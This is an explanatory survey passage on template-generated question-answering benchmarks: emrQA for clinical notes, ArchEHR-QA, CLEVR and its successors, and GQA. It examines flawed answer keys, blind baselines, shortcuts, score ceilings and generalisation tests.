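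The 2% is also low because most of the 50 mismatches were over where an answer starts and ends. Among the five in each part that look like real errors, one may have involved medical knowledge. Pampari and colleagues, whose scoring accepted many boundary differences, had found that 10% of DrQA's errors on a sample of 50 required medical reasoning, while 38% required combining several sentences. All of these samples are small. The 39% seems to describe fairly what a person would have to know, but it's a poor guide to how hard the questions were for a trained system, because the answer so often repeated the question's key phrase.

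### Most of the training questions were redundant

emrQA has thousands of questions per template, so the researchers tested how many a system needs. They split the notes into training, development and test sets in the ratio 7:1:2, so that no test note appeared in training. They then removed some of the training questions from each note and retrained DocReader on the rest.

DocReader scored roughly as well when trained on 20% of the Medication questions (about 31,000 of 154,684) as when trained on all of them. For Relation, 5% was enough (about 31,000 of 621,428).

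This experiment removed questions but kept every training note, and 31,000 questions still amount to hundreds per template. So it shows that filling the same templates more times added little, but not that a system could manage with fewer notes or fewer kinds of question. Later work by part of the same group suggests that using more notes does help. In *CliniQG4QA*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained DocReader on machine-generated questions about a new collection of notes, and its score rose steadily as they covered more notes.

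Raghavan and colleagues list redundancy as a limitation of emrKBQA because many of its questions differ only in the value inserted into the template. emrQA's test sets have the same problem, since the 45,192 Medication test questions concern just 53 notes.

### Scores near the ceiling

If an expert's answers get an F1 of 74.7 against the Medication key, a system that answered exactly as the expert did would also get 74.7. By this standard, the systems of 2020 had almost no room to improve.

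| | Medication exact match | Medication F1 | Relation exact match | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers (50 questions each) | 26.0% | 74.7 | 92.0% | 95.4 |
| DocReader | 25.7% | 70.5 | 86.9% | 94.9 |
| ClinicalBERT | 24.1% | 69.1 | 85.3% | 93.1 |

The expert figures come from only 50 questions each, so the ceiling is approximate. A system trained on emrQA can also exceed it by learning patterns in the answer key, such as where the lines tend to break, that an expert asked for a sensible answer has no reason to imitate. This seems to have happened in an experiment that Yue and colleagues report in an appendix. They gave DocReader only the section of the note that contained the answer, about 100 words on average. Its Medication scores rose to 33.5% exact match and 77.1 F1, both higher than the experts'. It is more likely that DocReader had become better at predicting the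 flawed key than that it understood the notes better than the experts did.

The table's other surprise is that ClinicalBERT scored lower than DocReader. ClinicalBERT is the language model BERT with further training on hospital notes, and BERT models were then well ahead of older designs on SQuAD. The researchers wondered whether the length of the notes put ClinicalBERT at a disadvantage, but the models ranked in the same order on the shorter sections. They also suggested that the questions were so easy that a simpler model could learn the patterns.

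They tested this by training a basic reader and labelling each template "easy" if the reader scored above its overall average on it. Easy templates accounted for 73% of the Medication test questions and 91% of the Relation ones. Because "easy" is relative to an average, those percentages are hard to interpret on their own. DocReader's F1 of 89.6 on the "hard" Relation questions is more informative.

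### Fifty new questions

To test whether a system that scores 94.9 on Relation would be useful in another hospital, medical experts wrote 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and marked the answers. DocReader and ClinicalBERT had trained only on emrQA's Relation questions.

The experts wrote three groups of questions:

- **Known templates.** These 12 questions use emrQA templates with fillers that the training set lacks, such as "How was the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis made?"
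- **Paraphrases.** These 21 questions reword emrQA's templates. For example, "Does he have any evidence of |problem| in |test|?" led to "Was an edema found in the physical exam?"
- **New questions.** These 17 questions ask for things that emrQA doesn't cover, such as which chemotherapy drugs the patient is receiving.

| | Questions | DocReader exact matches | DocReader F1 | ClinicalBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
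| Known templates | 12 | 7 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Paraphrases | 21 | 8 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| New questions | 17 | 5 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
| All 50 | 50 | 20 | 53.3 | 60.2 |
| emrQA Relation test set | 181,464 | – | 94.9 | 93.1 |

DocReader's F1 fell by about 23 points on new notes, even when the wording of the templates stayed the same. The notes differed in style and subject, the terms filled into the templates were unfamiliar, and people rather than a program had marked the answers. Any of these could account for the fall, and the test can't separate their effects. Rewording the templates lowered F1 by another 14 points, and asking for new kinds of information lowered it by another 22.

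The groups are too small to measure those steps precisely. In the group of 12, one question changes exact match by more than 8 percentage points. By a standard calculation, 7 right out of 12 is consistent with a true rate from about 32% to 81%, and 5 out of 17 is consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 53%. The overall drop from emrQA is far too large to be chance, but the order of the three groups is less certain.

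ClinicalBERT, which had scored lower than DocReader on emrQA, scored 7 points higher in F1, although it had one fewer exact match. Yue and colleagues note that ClinicalBERT's earlier training included MIMIC-III notes, which may have helped. Even so, someone choosing a system for that hospital by emrQA scores might have chosen the wrong one.

### Separating wording from everything else

Rawat and colleagues, writing in the same year, measured the effect of wording more cleanly, because they changed the training templates and kept the test questions and answer key the same. The last section gave their results for a model that sees only the sentence with the answer. They also tried a more realistic version, with 15 to 20 other sentences around it. In this version, ClinicalBERT's F1 score was 72.5 when it had trained on all the templates and 65.5 when the test templates were new. Their improved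 model scored 67.2 on the new templates, a much smaller recovery than with single sentences.

They repeated the experiment on questions they had generated in the emrQA manner from MADE, a set of records with annotations of drugs and side effects. New wordings lowered ClinicalBERT's score by only 2 points with the longer passages and 3.5 with single sentences. Across both datasets, unseen wording lowered scores by between 2 and 8 points, much less than the 42-point gap between DocReader's scores on emrQA and on the 50 new questions. Most of that gap probably came from the new notes, the new kinds of question and the different answer key.

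*CliniQG4QA* described the 50-question test as too small and introduced a larger one. Three clinical experts assembled 1,287 questions on 36 MIMIC-III notes, writing 312 themselves and keeping 975 machine-generated suggestions that read naturally and had the right answer.

DocReader, again after training on emrQA, got an F1 score of 80.0 on this set, well below 94.9 but far above 53.3. The machine-generated questions came from models that had learned from emrQA, but they don't seem to have made the test easier, since DocReader did better on the questions that the experts wrote (83.7) than on the machine-generated ones they kept (78.8). A likelier reason for the higher score is that the earlier test included 17 questions chosen to be unlike anything in emrQA. The experts in the later test could ask about anything in the note, but they could see the machine's suggestions, and their own questions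 may have stayed close to the usual types.

An example from the later test shows how relying on matching words can fail. The question is "Why did the patient get abd pain?", and the note reads "abd pain: suspect secondary to chronic pancreatitis". After training on emrQA, DocReader answered "5. abd pain", which repeats the question's key phrase and leaves out the reason. After training on varied machine-generated questions about MIMIC-III notes, it returned the whole line. The best training set of this kind raised exact match on the full test from 63.5% to 71.6%.

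### Who still uses emrQA

Researchers continued to train and test on emrQA after these results. In *Clinical QA 2.0*, Pattnayak, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained ClinicalBERT to find an answer and also sort it into one of five categories, such as diagnosis or medication. They report that the extra task improved the F1 score for finding answers by 2.2%. They chose emrQA partly because it comes from real clinical notes and not synthetic data. The notes are real, but a program made the questions and chose the answer lines.

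The study used all 455,837 question-answer pairs from the original release and split them 80/10/10 by stratified sampling. The paper doesn't mention keeping notes or templates separate across the splits, so this appears to be an instance split. A gain of 2.2% on such a split could reflect better reading or a better fit to the answer key, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

According to the paper, software assigned the category labels by recognising medical terms in the answers. But the paper's counts of 141,243 diagnosis answers and 255,908 medication answers exactly match the numbers of pairs that emrQA drew from its Relations and Medications annotations. If the labels depend on the annotation set instead of the answer's content, a model could score well on categories by learning to recognise where a question came from.

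Other researchers have moved away from emrQA. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models read a patient's full history. They classed emrQA as a single-document benchmark and used only question sets that clinical experts had written or verified, including the 1,287 questions from *CliniQG4QA*. They also ran a blind baseline to see how much a model could answer from memory, and found stronger signs of memorisation in smaller models.

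Language models now do well on some questions about patients' records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports tests of 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast-screening and breast-cancer patients, with two wordings of each question. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of questions correctly in the main wording. It dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

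Wording still has a modest effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When a model got the same positive question twice, its answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so most of the inconsistency occurred even when the question didn't change. The experiment reversed the slant of the question, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of a neutral paraphrase.

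### ArchEHR-QA

The clearest alternative to emrQA's method is to have experts match real questions to real notes, one case at a time. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) did this for 134 cases in the ArchEHR-QA benchmark, described in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*. The questions come from patients and their families instead of doctors.

No public source holds both patients' questions and those patients' records, so the researchers had to pair them up:

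1. They searched a public health forum for posts that mentioned things like "ICU" or "emergency room".
2. For each post, a search program found ten MIMIC discharge summaries about similar cases, and the researchers kept only notes that could answer the question.
3. They made small changes to the post to fit the note, such as "mother" to "father", but kept what the person wanted to know.
4. With a clinician, they wrote a short professional version of the question and labelled each sentence of the note as essential, supplementary or not relevant.
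5. Clinicians revised the labels and wrote an answer of about 75 words.

In one case, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father, who had an aortic aneurysm. The clinician's version of the question is "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?" According to the essential sentences, the aneurysm had ruptured and he went straight to the operating room. A system has to connect the rupture to the decision to operate and explain it to a worried relative.

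The method also has weaknesses. Each post was about someone other than the patient in the note. The researchers added standard diagnosis names to both texts before the search program ranked notes by shared terms, so questions and notes may still share more vocabulary than they would in a hospital. The researchers also cut irrelevant paragraphs, which makes the evidence easier to find. The sample is very small, with 134 cases.

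The labels in ArchEHR-QA are also open to dispute, but here the researchers report how often reviewers changed them. Clinicians kept 77.1% of the 3,450 sentence labels they reviewed, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. The most common change in both rounds was from "essential" to "supplementary". Experts disagree often enough about which sentences matter that a system can't be expected to score 100 on ArchEHR-QA either.

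Soni and Demner-Fushman scored systems on whether they cited the essential sentences and on how closely their answers resembled the clinician's. The best of three open models, Llama 4, got an F1 score of 51.8 for citations. When the researchers compared answers with the note's essential sentences instead of the clinician's answer, a simple program that copied sentences from the note scored highest. They attributed this to the scoring methods' bias toward overlapping words.

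ArchEHR-QA then became the basis of a yearly competition. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) reports that the system that came second overall in 2025 scored 59.3 for its citations. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which has 167 cases and four separate tasks: rewriting the patient's question, finding the evidence, writing the answer, and matching each sentence of an answer to its support in the note. Scoring the tasks separately makes it possible to distinguish a system that finds the right lines but explains them badly from one that does the reverse.

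Automatic generation has also returned, with more human checking. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) presents a program that generates questions and answers from a patient's notes over time, so that hospitals can keep testing their systems on new material. Nineteen clinicians validated the generator. The resulting benchmark, BRIE, has just over five hundred questions with verified answers.

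## How CLEVR generates questions about simulated scenes

Many of emrQA's errors came from its annotations, which left out facts or broke off mid-sentence. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *CLEVR* with a program that made up a list of objects and then drew a picture from it, instead of labelling existing pictures. The annotations are complete because the picture contains only the objects on the list.

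CLEVR's name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from onlookers. The researchers suspected that systems answering questions about photographs did something similar. For example, people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when a photograph shows snow, so a system can guess "snow" without using the image.

Each CLEVR picture shows three to ten objects. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. A scene graph lists the objects with their attributes and positions. The program that places the objects leaves small gaps between them so that it is clear which one is further left. CLEVR has 100,000 pictures and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct.

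### From program to wording to answer

CLEVR's questions come from 90 question families. Each family has one program template (a logical form with slots) and about four question templates that word it differently. The researchers wrote one or two wordings per family and paid online workers to rewrite them. The generator also swaps in synonyms, such as "ball" for "sphere".

Some slots in a template can stay empty. For example, the template "How many {color} {material} things are there?" becomes "How many red things are there?" when the color is "red" and the material is left empty. The matching program is `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`.

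Longer questions chain more functions together. Suppose a scene contains these four objects, from left to right:

| Object | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Large red metal cube |
| 2 | Small gray rubber sphere |
| 3 | Small blue metal cube |
| 4 | Large green rubber cylinder |

The question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has this program:

```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
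    relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))
```

The computer runs it from the inside out:

1. `scene` returns all four objects.
2. `filter_shape` keeps the sphere, object 2.
3. `unique` checks that there is exactly one sphere.
4. `relate` returns everything to the right of it, objects 3 and 4.
5. `filter_shape` keeps the cube, object 3, and `unique` checks that there is only one.
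6. `query_color` returns "blue", which becomes the gold answer.

Programs can also branch. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" The program finds the cylinders and the blocks separately, merges the two sets, keeps the large objects and counts them. For the paper's example picture, the answer is 0.

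### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

If the scene above had a second cube to the right of the sphere, the question about the cube's colour would be ill-posed, because "the cube" could mean either cube. The `unique` step would fail, and the generator would reject the question.

If the scene had no red cube, the question would be degenerate. Only one cube would be left, so a system could ignore the sphere and answer "What color is the cube?" instead. The gold answer would still be correct, but the question would be easier than it looks.

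CLEVR's question generator fills a template's slots with a depth-first search, because filling them at random would produce mostly bad questions. The search fills one slot at a time, checks the partial question against the scene graph, and backs up when it can't become a valid question. If a scene has no spheres, for example, the search abandons every question about something beside a sphere without filling the remaining slots. This lets the generator avoid trying every possible filling. An object's description has four slots, any of which can be empty, which allows 324 descriptions. The largest templates, with four objects and three directions, have 19 slots and about 700 billion possible fillings.

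Template-generated questions need checking even when the scene annotations are complete. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) filled templates from CLEVR's scene graphs to make 600 new questions, then removed 138 after an audit. Questions about spatial relations had the most problems. Among the 150 in that category, 70 referred to an object that wasn't unique and 24 had more than one correct answer.

### Evening out the answers

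CLEVR's generator uses rejection sampling to make the answers within each question family about equally frequent, discarding some of the questions with common answers. It balances each family separately because questions in a family share their wording, which a system could otherwise learn to associate with an answer.

To check the result, the researchers trained a neural network as a blind baseline. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) gives its exact scores. The table compares them with the scores from always giving the most common answer for each question type.

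| Question asks | Most common answer | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An object's colour | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| An object's shape | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| An object's size | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| An object's material | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Whether an object exists | 50.2% | 61.8% |
| How many objects there are | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Whether two groups are equal in number | 51.4% | 63.0% |
| Whether one group is smaller | 51.6% | 73.2% |
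| Whether one group is larger | 50.5% | 71.7% |

Balancing the answers worked for questions about attributes. With eight colours, a guess is right 12.5% of the time, and a baseline that saw only the question did no better. It also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions that compare two objects' attributes.

The other question types kept some bias. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so the answer may be "no" more often when the description is longer. For the same reason, when a question compares the sizes of two groups, the group with the longer description is more likely to be the smaller one. Large counts are rare in scenes with at most ten objects, so the generator could make the answers to counting questions more evenly distributed, but not equally common.

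*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) described more artefacts. Some counting questions containing "or" never have the answer 0. The check for degenerate questions covers only spatial relations, so it misses degenerate questions that use phrases such as "the same size as the sphere".

Some shortcuts require the picture but not all of the reasoning. For example, to answer a question about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere, a system can look for a purple cube in the front half of the picture and ignore the sphere. When the CLEVR researchers excluded questions of this kind, the best model of 2016 did significantly worse on the remaining attribute questions. The researchers could identify the excluded questions automatically by changing what "in front" meant in each program and checking whether the answer stayed the same.

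Of the 149,988 questions in CLEVR's test set, 17,335 (about 12%) also occur in the training set. They are paired with different images, so their answers can differ, and memorising a question helps little without the image. A more important limit is that CLEVR uses an instance split, so the test doesn't measure whether a system can handle a new kind of question.

### What near-perfect scores proved

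The best of the original models scored about 70%. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9% with a model that translates each question into a program and runs it using small neural networks, one for each function. That model learned from all 700,000 training programs, but a version that used only 18,000 scored 95.4%. People scored 92.6% on a sample of 5,500 questions, with three online workers voting on each answer. By 2018, a system called NS-VQA had a reported accuracy of 99.8%.

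These systems had learned to answer questions like CLEVR's about pictures like CLEVR's, and the 2017 model did much worse when either changed. After training only on short questions, it scored 95.9% on short ones and 55.3% on long ones, where a baseline that couldn't see the pictures scored 48.6%. In another test, its training pictures showed cubes in four of the colours and cylinders in the other four. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7% when the two shapes swapped colours. Training without any red cubes doesn't require a model to learn that "red" describes a colour and not a shape.

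*CLEVR: A Diagnostic Dataset for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning* (2017) warns that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", and notes that someone could hand-build a system for its small world that would fail elsewhere. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 64 handwritten rules that answers all 200 questions in a validation sample. The rules receive the correct scene and program for each question, so they don't have to interpret a picture or a sentence. The reasoning that remains after those two steps is simple enough to write by hand.

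The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) likewise identifies artificial scenes and templated language as CLEVR's main limitations. GQA, covered in the next section, applies the same method to real photographs.

### Questions written by people

For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues asked online workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that would be hard for "a smart robot". Three other workers then answered each question, and the researchers dropped any question that most of the three got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

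The model that had scored 95.4% on CLEVR scored 54.0% on the human-written questions. Further training on human-written questions raised its score to 66.6%, while a baseline given the same extra training but no images scored 36.5%.

Several things changed at once, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. People used words that CLEVR lacks, such as "box". They also used "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR, which defines these words by fixed directions relative to the camera. The answer key is certain to be right only under those definitions. Other questions, such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?", needed functions that CLEVR doesn't have.

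Ordinary questions might have been easier or harder than the ones the workers wrote. The workers were trying to be difficult, but they had read CLEVR questions first and could use only answers that CLEVR allows.

### Known parts in new combinations

Bahdanau and colleagues kept CLEVR's vocabulary, functions and pictures, and changed only how the parts of a question fit together. CLEVR can identify an object by its position ("the cube left of the ball") or by a shared property ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"), but its comparison questions use only positions. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote comparison questions that use shared properties. One asks whether a small cylinder made of the same material as a cyan cylinder is also the same colour as the block.

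CLOSURE has seven such tests, each with its own new template. They are stricter than a paraphrase split because both the logical forms and the wordings are new. The table shows results on four of the tests for three systems trained on CLEVR. Each cell gives accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions, followed by accuracy on CLOSURE.

| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position inside a shared-property description | 98.5 → 93.4 | 98.8 → 99.0 | 100 → 98.3 |
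| A comparison that uses a shared property | 98.9 → 66.2 | 99.2 → 65.3 | 100 → 96.1 |
| A position "and" a shared property | 96.1 → 41.4 | 98.9 → 63.7 | 100 → 33.3 |
| A count with "or" and a shared property | 91.0 → 34.4 | 95.3 → 75.2 | 100 → 69.5 |

FiLM and MAC are neural networks that take a picture and a question and produce an answer directly. Some of their scores are worse than they look because the questions have few possible answers. The comparison questions have yes/no answers, so 65% is only 15 points above guessing. The answers to the counting questions are split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so FiLM's 34.4% is about what random guessing would get.

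NS-VQA's low scores have a simpler explanation, which is that its errors in this experiment came from translating questions into programs, the only thing it had to learn. It translated CLEVR's own questions almost perfectly but often failed when a familiar phrase appeared in an unfamiliar place. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the counting test.

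The 2017 model scored 37.6% on the "and" test and only 64.9% when given the correct programs, so translating questions into programs was not its only problem. The small networks that carried out the functions had evidently not learned to work in new arrangements.

Training the systems on 36 questions from each of the seven tests restored much of their lost accuracy. When the questions came with their programs, NS-VQA answered practically every test question correctly. MAC improved too, but on six of the seven tests it stayed 5 to 20 points below its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions. The original failures therefore show that nearly 700,000 training questions had not taught the systems to handle the new combinations, and that CLEVR's own test set could not reveal this. They don't show that the designs were incapable of handling them.

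### Current multimodal models

Researchers have since tested general-purpose models on several successors to CLEVR. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-RFT*, used CLEVR-Math, which adds arithmetic to block scenes, and Super-CLEVR, whose scenes contain vehicles. These results are for models from 2024, without extra training:

| Model | CLEVR-Math | Super-CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 34.3% |
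| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.6% | 42.1% |

Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, scored far higher than the other models on CLEVR-Math but only slightly higher on Super-CLEVR. Earlier exposure to similar material could explain this, though the scores can't confirm it. The *CLEVR* website publishes the answers, scene graphs and programs for all training and validation questions. Arithmetic also contributed to the low Super-CLEVR score, since the model correctly answered only 4.8% of questions that mix addition with subtraction.

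CLEVR's successors also need their own blind baselines. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports that a model given only the questions scored between 41% and 49% on versions of CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, three datasets in the same style. On MOVi-C, this blind model scored 48.7%, while the best comparable model that also received the image scored 62.0%.

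*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 scenes made with CLEVR's rendering software. A model receives one picture and must say how pairs of objects would be arranged from other viewpoints, such as after a quarter turn around the table. From images, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved an F1 score of 94.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 80.3, while Kimi K2.5 and two versions of Qwen 3.5 scored between 71 and 74.

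The models did best from the viewpoint in the picture and worst after quarter turns, when left and right become front and behind. The task was also harder with many scenes in one prompt, and Gemini's score fell to 68.2 with 20 scenes. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what the best systems can do.

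## How GQA generates questions from annotated photographs

Unlike a CLEVR picture, an ordinary photograph doesn't come with a list of its objects, so people have to write one. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) took its lists from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that online workers had described object by object. Several of GQA's problems arise because those workers were writing general descriptions rather than an answer key for a test.

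GQA has 22,669,678 questions about 113,018 photographs, including a balanced subset of 1.7 million. It was designed to improve on VQA, a set of human-written questions about photographs. Systems could often answer VQA's questions by guessing, since most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden.

### Cleaning the scene graphs

Visual Genome's scene graphs give each object a bounding box and usually one to three attributes, and record relations between objects, such as "girl, eating, cake". Crowd workers typed these labels freely, so the same thing can appear under several names and spellings. Hudson and Manning fixed typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

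GQA removes annotated relations that would produce strange questions, such as "woman, in, shirt" and "hand, hugging, bear". It then adds facts that a program can work out, such as which of two objects is further left and whether they share a colour. It also adds the weather or the kind of place when the objects make it obvious.

### From graph to program to wording

GQA uses 524 question templates, which Hudson and Manning call patterns, divided into 117 groups. The templates in a group share one program, so they are paraphrases of one another. The researchers wrote 250 templates by hand and made the other 274 from VQA questions by replacing words with slots.

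Suppose a cleaned scene graph contains these objects:

| Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Table | White | – |
| Bowl | Blue | – |
| First apple | Red | On the table |
| Second apple | Green | In the bowl |

The generator could make a question from it as follows:

1. It selects a fact to ask about, here that the first apple is red.
2. It picks a suitable template at random, such as `What|Which <type> [do you think] <is> <theObject>?` The bar separates alternative words and the square brackets mark an optional phrase.
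3. It looks for a way to refer to the apple. "The apple" could mean either one, and "the red apple" would give away the answer, so it uses the indirect reference "the apple on the white table".
4. It fills in the program: `select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color`. This finds the table, checks that it is white, moves to the apple on it and returns the apple's colour.
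5. It fills in the wording, which gives "What color is the apple on the white table?" The short gold answer is "red" and the long one is "The apple is red."

GQA's questions are complicated because the generator can put one indirect reference inside another. By the researchers' count, 52% of GQA questions combine several steps in this way, compared with 3% in the second version of VQA. The generator also avoids questions that tend to have several right answers, such as "What is on the table?"

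### Decoys

To write a question whose answer is "no", the generator needs a decoy, which is something that isn't in the picture or isn't true of it. If a girl is eating cake, the generator might ask whether she is eating ice cream. It chooses a decoy that often goes with the subject and fits the rest of the scene, because asking whether she is eating a bicycle would be too easy. The researchers also listed concepts that are too similar to use as decoys for each other. For example, the generator won't ask whether a pink object is orange, because people might disagree.

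### Balancing the answers

The generator's first output had the same bias as VQA, since most apples in photographs are red. To reduce this bias, Hudson and Manning grouped the questions by type of answer (such as colour) and then by subject (such as the colour of apples), and discarded some of the questions with common answers in each group.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, of which 800 have the answer "red", 150 "green" and 50 "yellow". If the most common answer can have at most twice as many questions as the others combined, the program discards 400 "red" questions, leaving 400 "red" and 200 others. It then compares the combined total for "red" and "green" with the total for the remaining answers, and continues down the list. Further limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers preserve their order of frequency, so "red" stays the most common and "yellow"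 the least.

This raised the answers' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 72%. The researchers also removed near-duplicate questions and adjusted the mix of question types, which reduced the total to 1.7 million questions.

Hudson and Manning deliberately kept the answers in the same order of frequency. They regard an educated guess as a legitimate strategy for a person or a machine, and wanted to make guessing less successful without making the data unrealistic. "Red" is therefore still the best guess for the color of an apple.

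### How much a blind model could answer

The table shows accuracy on GQA's test set in 2019. The first column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for each kind of question and subject. MAC, which scored almost perfectly on CLEVR, was the best model tested.

| | Most common answer | Blind baseline | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 17.0% | 22.7% | 38.9% | 87.4% |
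| Questions with two possible answers | 47.5% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 91.2% |
| Questions about whether an object exists | 54.0% | 74.3% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| All questions | 31.3% | 41.1% | 54.1% | 89.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 42.1% for the blind baseline.) The figures for people come from 4,000 questions, with five online workers voting on each.

Blind models scored 67% on the two-answer questions in VQA's second version and 27% on the open ones. On GQA, they scored about 5 points lower on both types. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different questions, but balancing seems to have reduced guessing only modestly.

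The questions about whether an object exists look the weakest. The blind baseline answered 74.3% of them correctly, and MAC, which was given the image, scored only 7 points higher. Always giving the most common answer for the object scored 54.0%, so the blind baseline must have used information in the rest of the question. Perhaps the decoys, though plausible, still produced combinations rarely found in real scenes.

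MAC also did better on questions with more words but worse on those with more reasoning steps. Hudson and Manning suggest that longer wordings may contain more hints.

GQA also has no "why" questions or questions that require reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts. When the MAC model was trained on GQA and tested on VQA's human-written questions, it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% when it was trained on VQA itself. The 16-point gap suggests that GQA's questions differ a good deal from what people ask, though Hudson and Manning took the 52.1% as evidence that the questions are realistic.

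### The consistency metric

Because every GQA question has a program, the researchers could work out which questions follow from which. Anyone who knows that an apple is red also knows the answer to "Is the apple green?" Their consistency metric tests whether a model's answers fit together in this way:

```
consistency = (1 / |Q|) × Σ (c_q / |E_q|), summed over every q in Q
```

Here Q is the set of questions the model answered correctly, E_q is the set of questions whose answers follow from q and its answer, and c_q is the number of questions in E_q that the model also answered correctly.

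Suppose a model correctly answers that an apple is red. That answer determines the answers to two other questions, "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" If the model answers "yes" to both, it gets one of the two right and scores 0.5. Suppose it also correctly answers that there is a red apple to the left of a white plate, and correctly answers all three questions that follow from that, scoring 1. Its consistency is the average of the two scores, or 75%.

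People scored 98.4% on consistency, MAC 81.6% and the blind baseline 68.7%. According to the paper's text, models like the blind one contradict themselves almost half the time, but the figure from its table is about 31%. A blind model can do this well partly because many of the questions that test consistency have only two possible answers.

The consistency metric leaves out any question the model got wrong. If a model answers that a red apple is green, and then answers "yes" when asked whether it is green, its answers are wrong but agree with each other, so the mistake doesn't affect its consistency. The metric also doesn't test whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, which ParaRel measures for facts.

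People's consistency was also much higher than their accuracy of 89.3%. When they agreed with the gold answer to one question, they almost always agreed with the answers that followed from it. This suggests that many of their answers were marked wrong because they disagreed with the scene graph about what was in the picture, not because they misread the questions.

### When a "no" is false

A Visual Genome scene graph may omit a bag that is in the photograph because nobody labelled it. If the generator then produces the question "Is there a bag in the picture?", the gold answer will be "no", and a system that correctly answers "yes" will lose a point. Missing labels can also make questions ambiguous. If the worker labelled only one of two dogs, the generator may refer to "the dog" even though a reader can't tell which dog is meant.

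Hudson and Manning acknowledged that Visual Genome can't guarantee that every object in a picture is labeled. Before relying on an object being absent or the only one of its kind, they ran object detectors, programs that find and name things in pictures. They set the detectors to report objects even on weak evidence, so that the generator would drop doubtful cases. This should have prevented many false answers, but the detectors were trained on Visual Genome, so they may have missed the same kinds of object that its annotators tended to skip.

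### Audits of the gold answers

Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, examined 600 GQA questions by hand and found six kinds of problem.

| Problem | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answer | 6.7% | A white door and a green logo are "the same color" |
| Object not clearly visible | 4.3% | "Does the marker look narrow?", with no marker in the picture |
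| Several objects fit | 5.8% | "The person in front of the cabinets", where two people stand |
| Several correct answers | 7.0% | "Street" for "road" |
| Synonym or broader term | 9.1% | "Batsman" for "batter" |
| Singular or plural | 1.0% | "Woman" for "women" |

GQA accepts only one answer per question and requires an exact match, so all six problems can lower a good system's score. The shares allow a rough estimate of the highest attainable score. If the six problems don't overlap, someone who sees every picture perfectly would miss all the questions with wrong gold answers and perhaps half of those with missing or ambiguous objects, and would score about 88%. If they also had an even chance of choosing the expected word when several are acceptable, they would score about 80%.

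People scored 89.3% in 2019, near the top of this range, possibly because the form they used suggested similar words from GQA's list of answers. As on emrQA, a trained model can also score above the estimate by learning patterns in the answer key, such as the use of "road" more often than "street".

Luo and colleagues measured how much exact matching lowers scores by rescoring two models. For each gold answer, they gathered related words from dictionaries and language models, used another model to check that each word could replace the original in real sentences, and kept the best six. The score of LXMERT, a leading model at the time, rose from 60.1% to 64.6%. The method is approximate because it uses the same words for an answer whatever the picture shows, and its set for "batter" includes "player". Even so, it recovered only 4.5 of LXMERT's roughly 40 points of error, so most of the errors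 had other causes.

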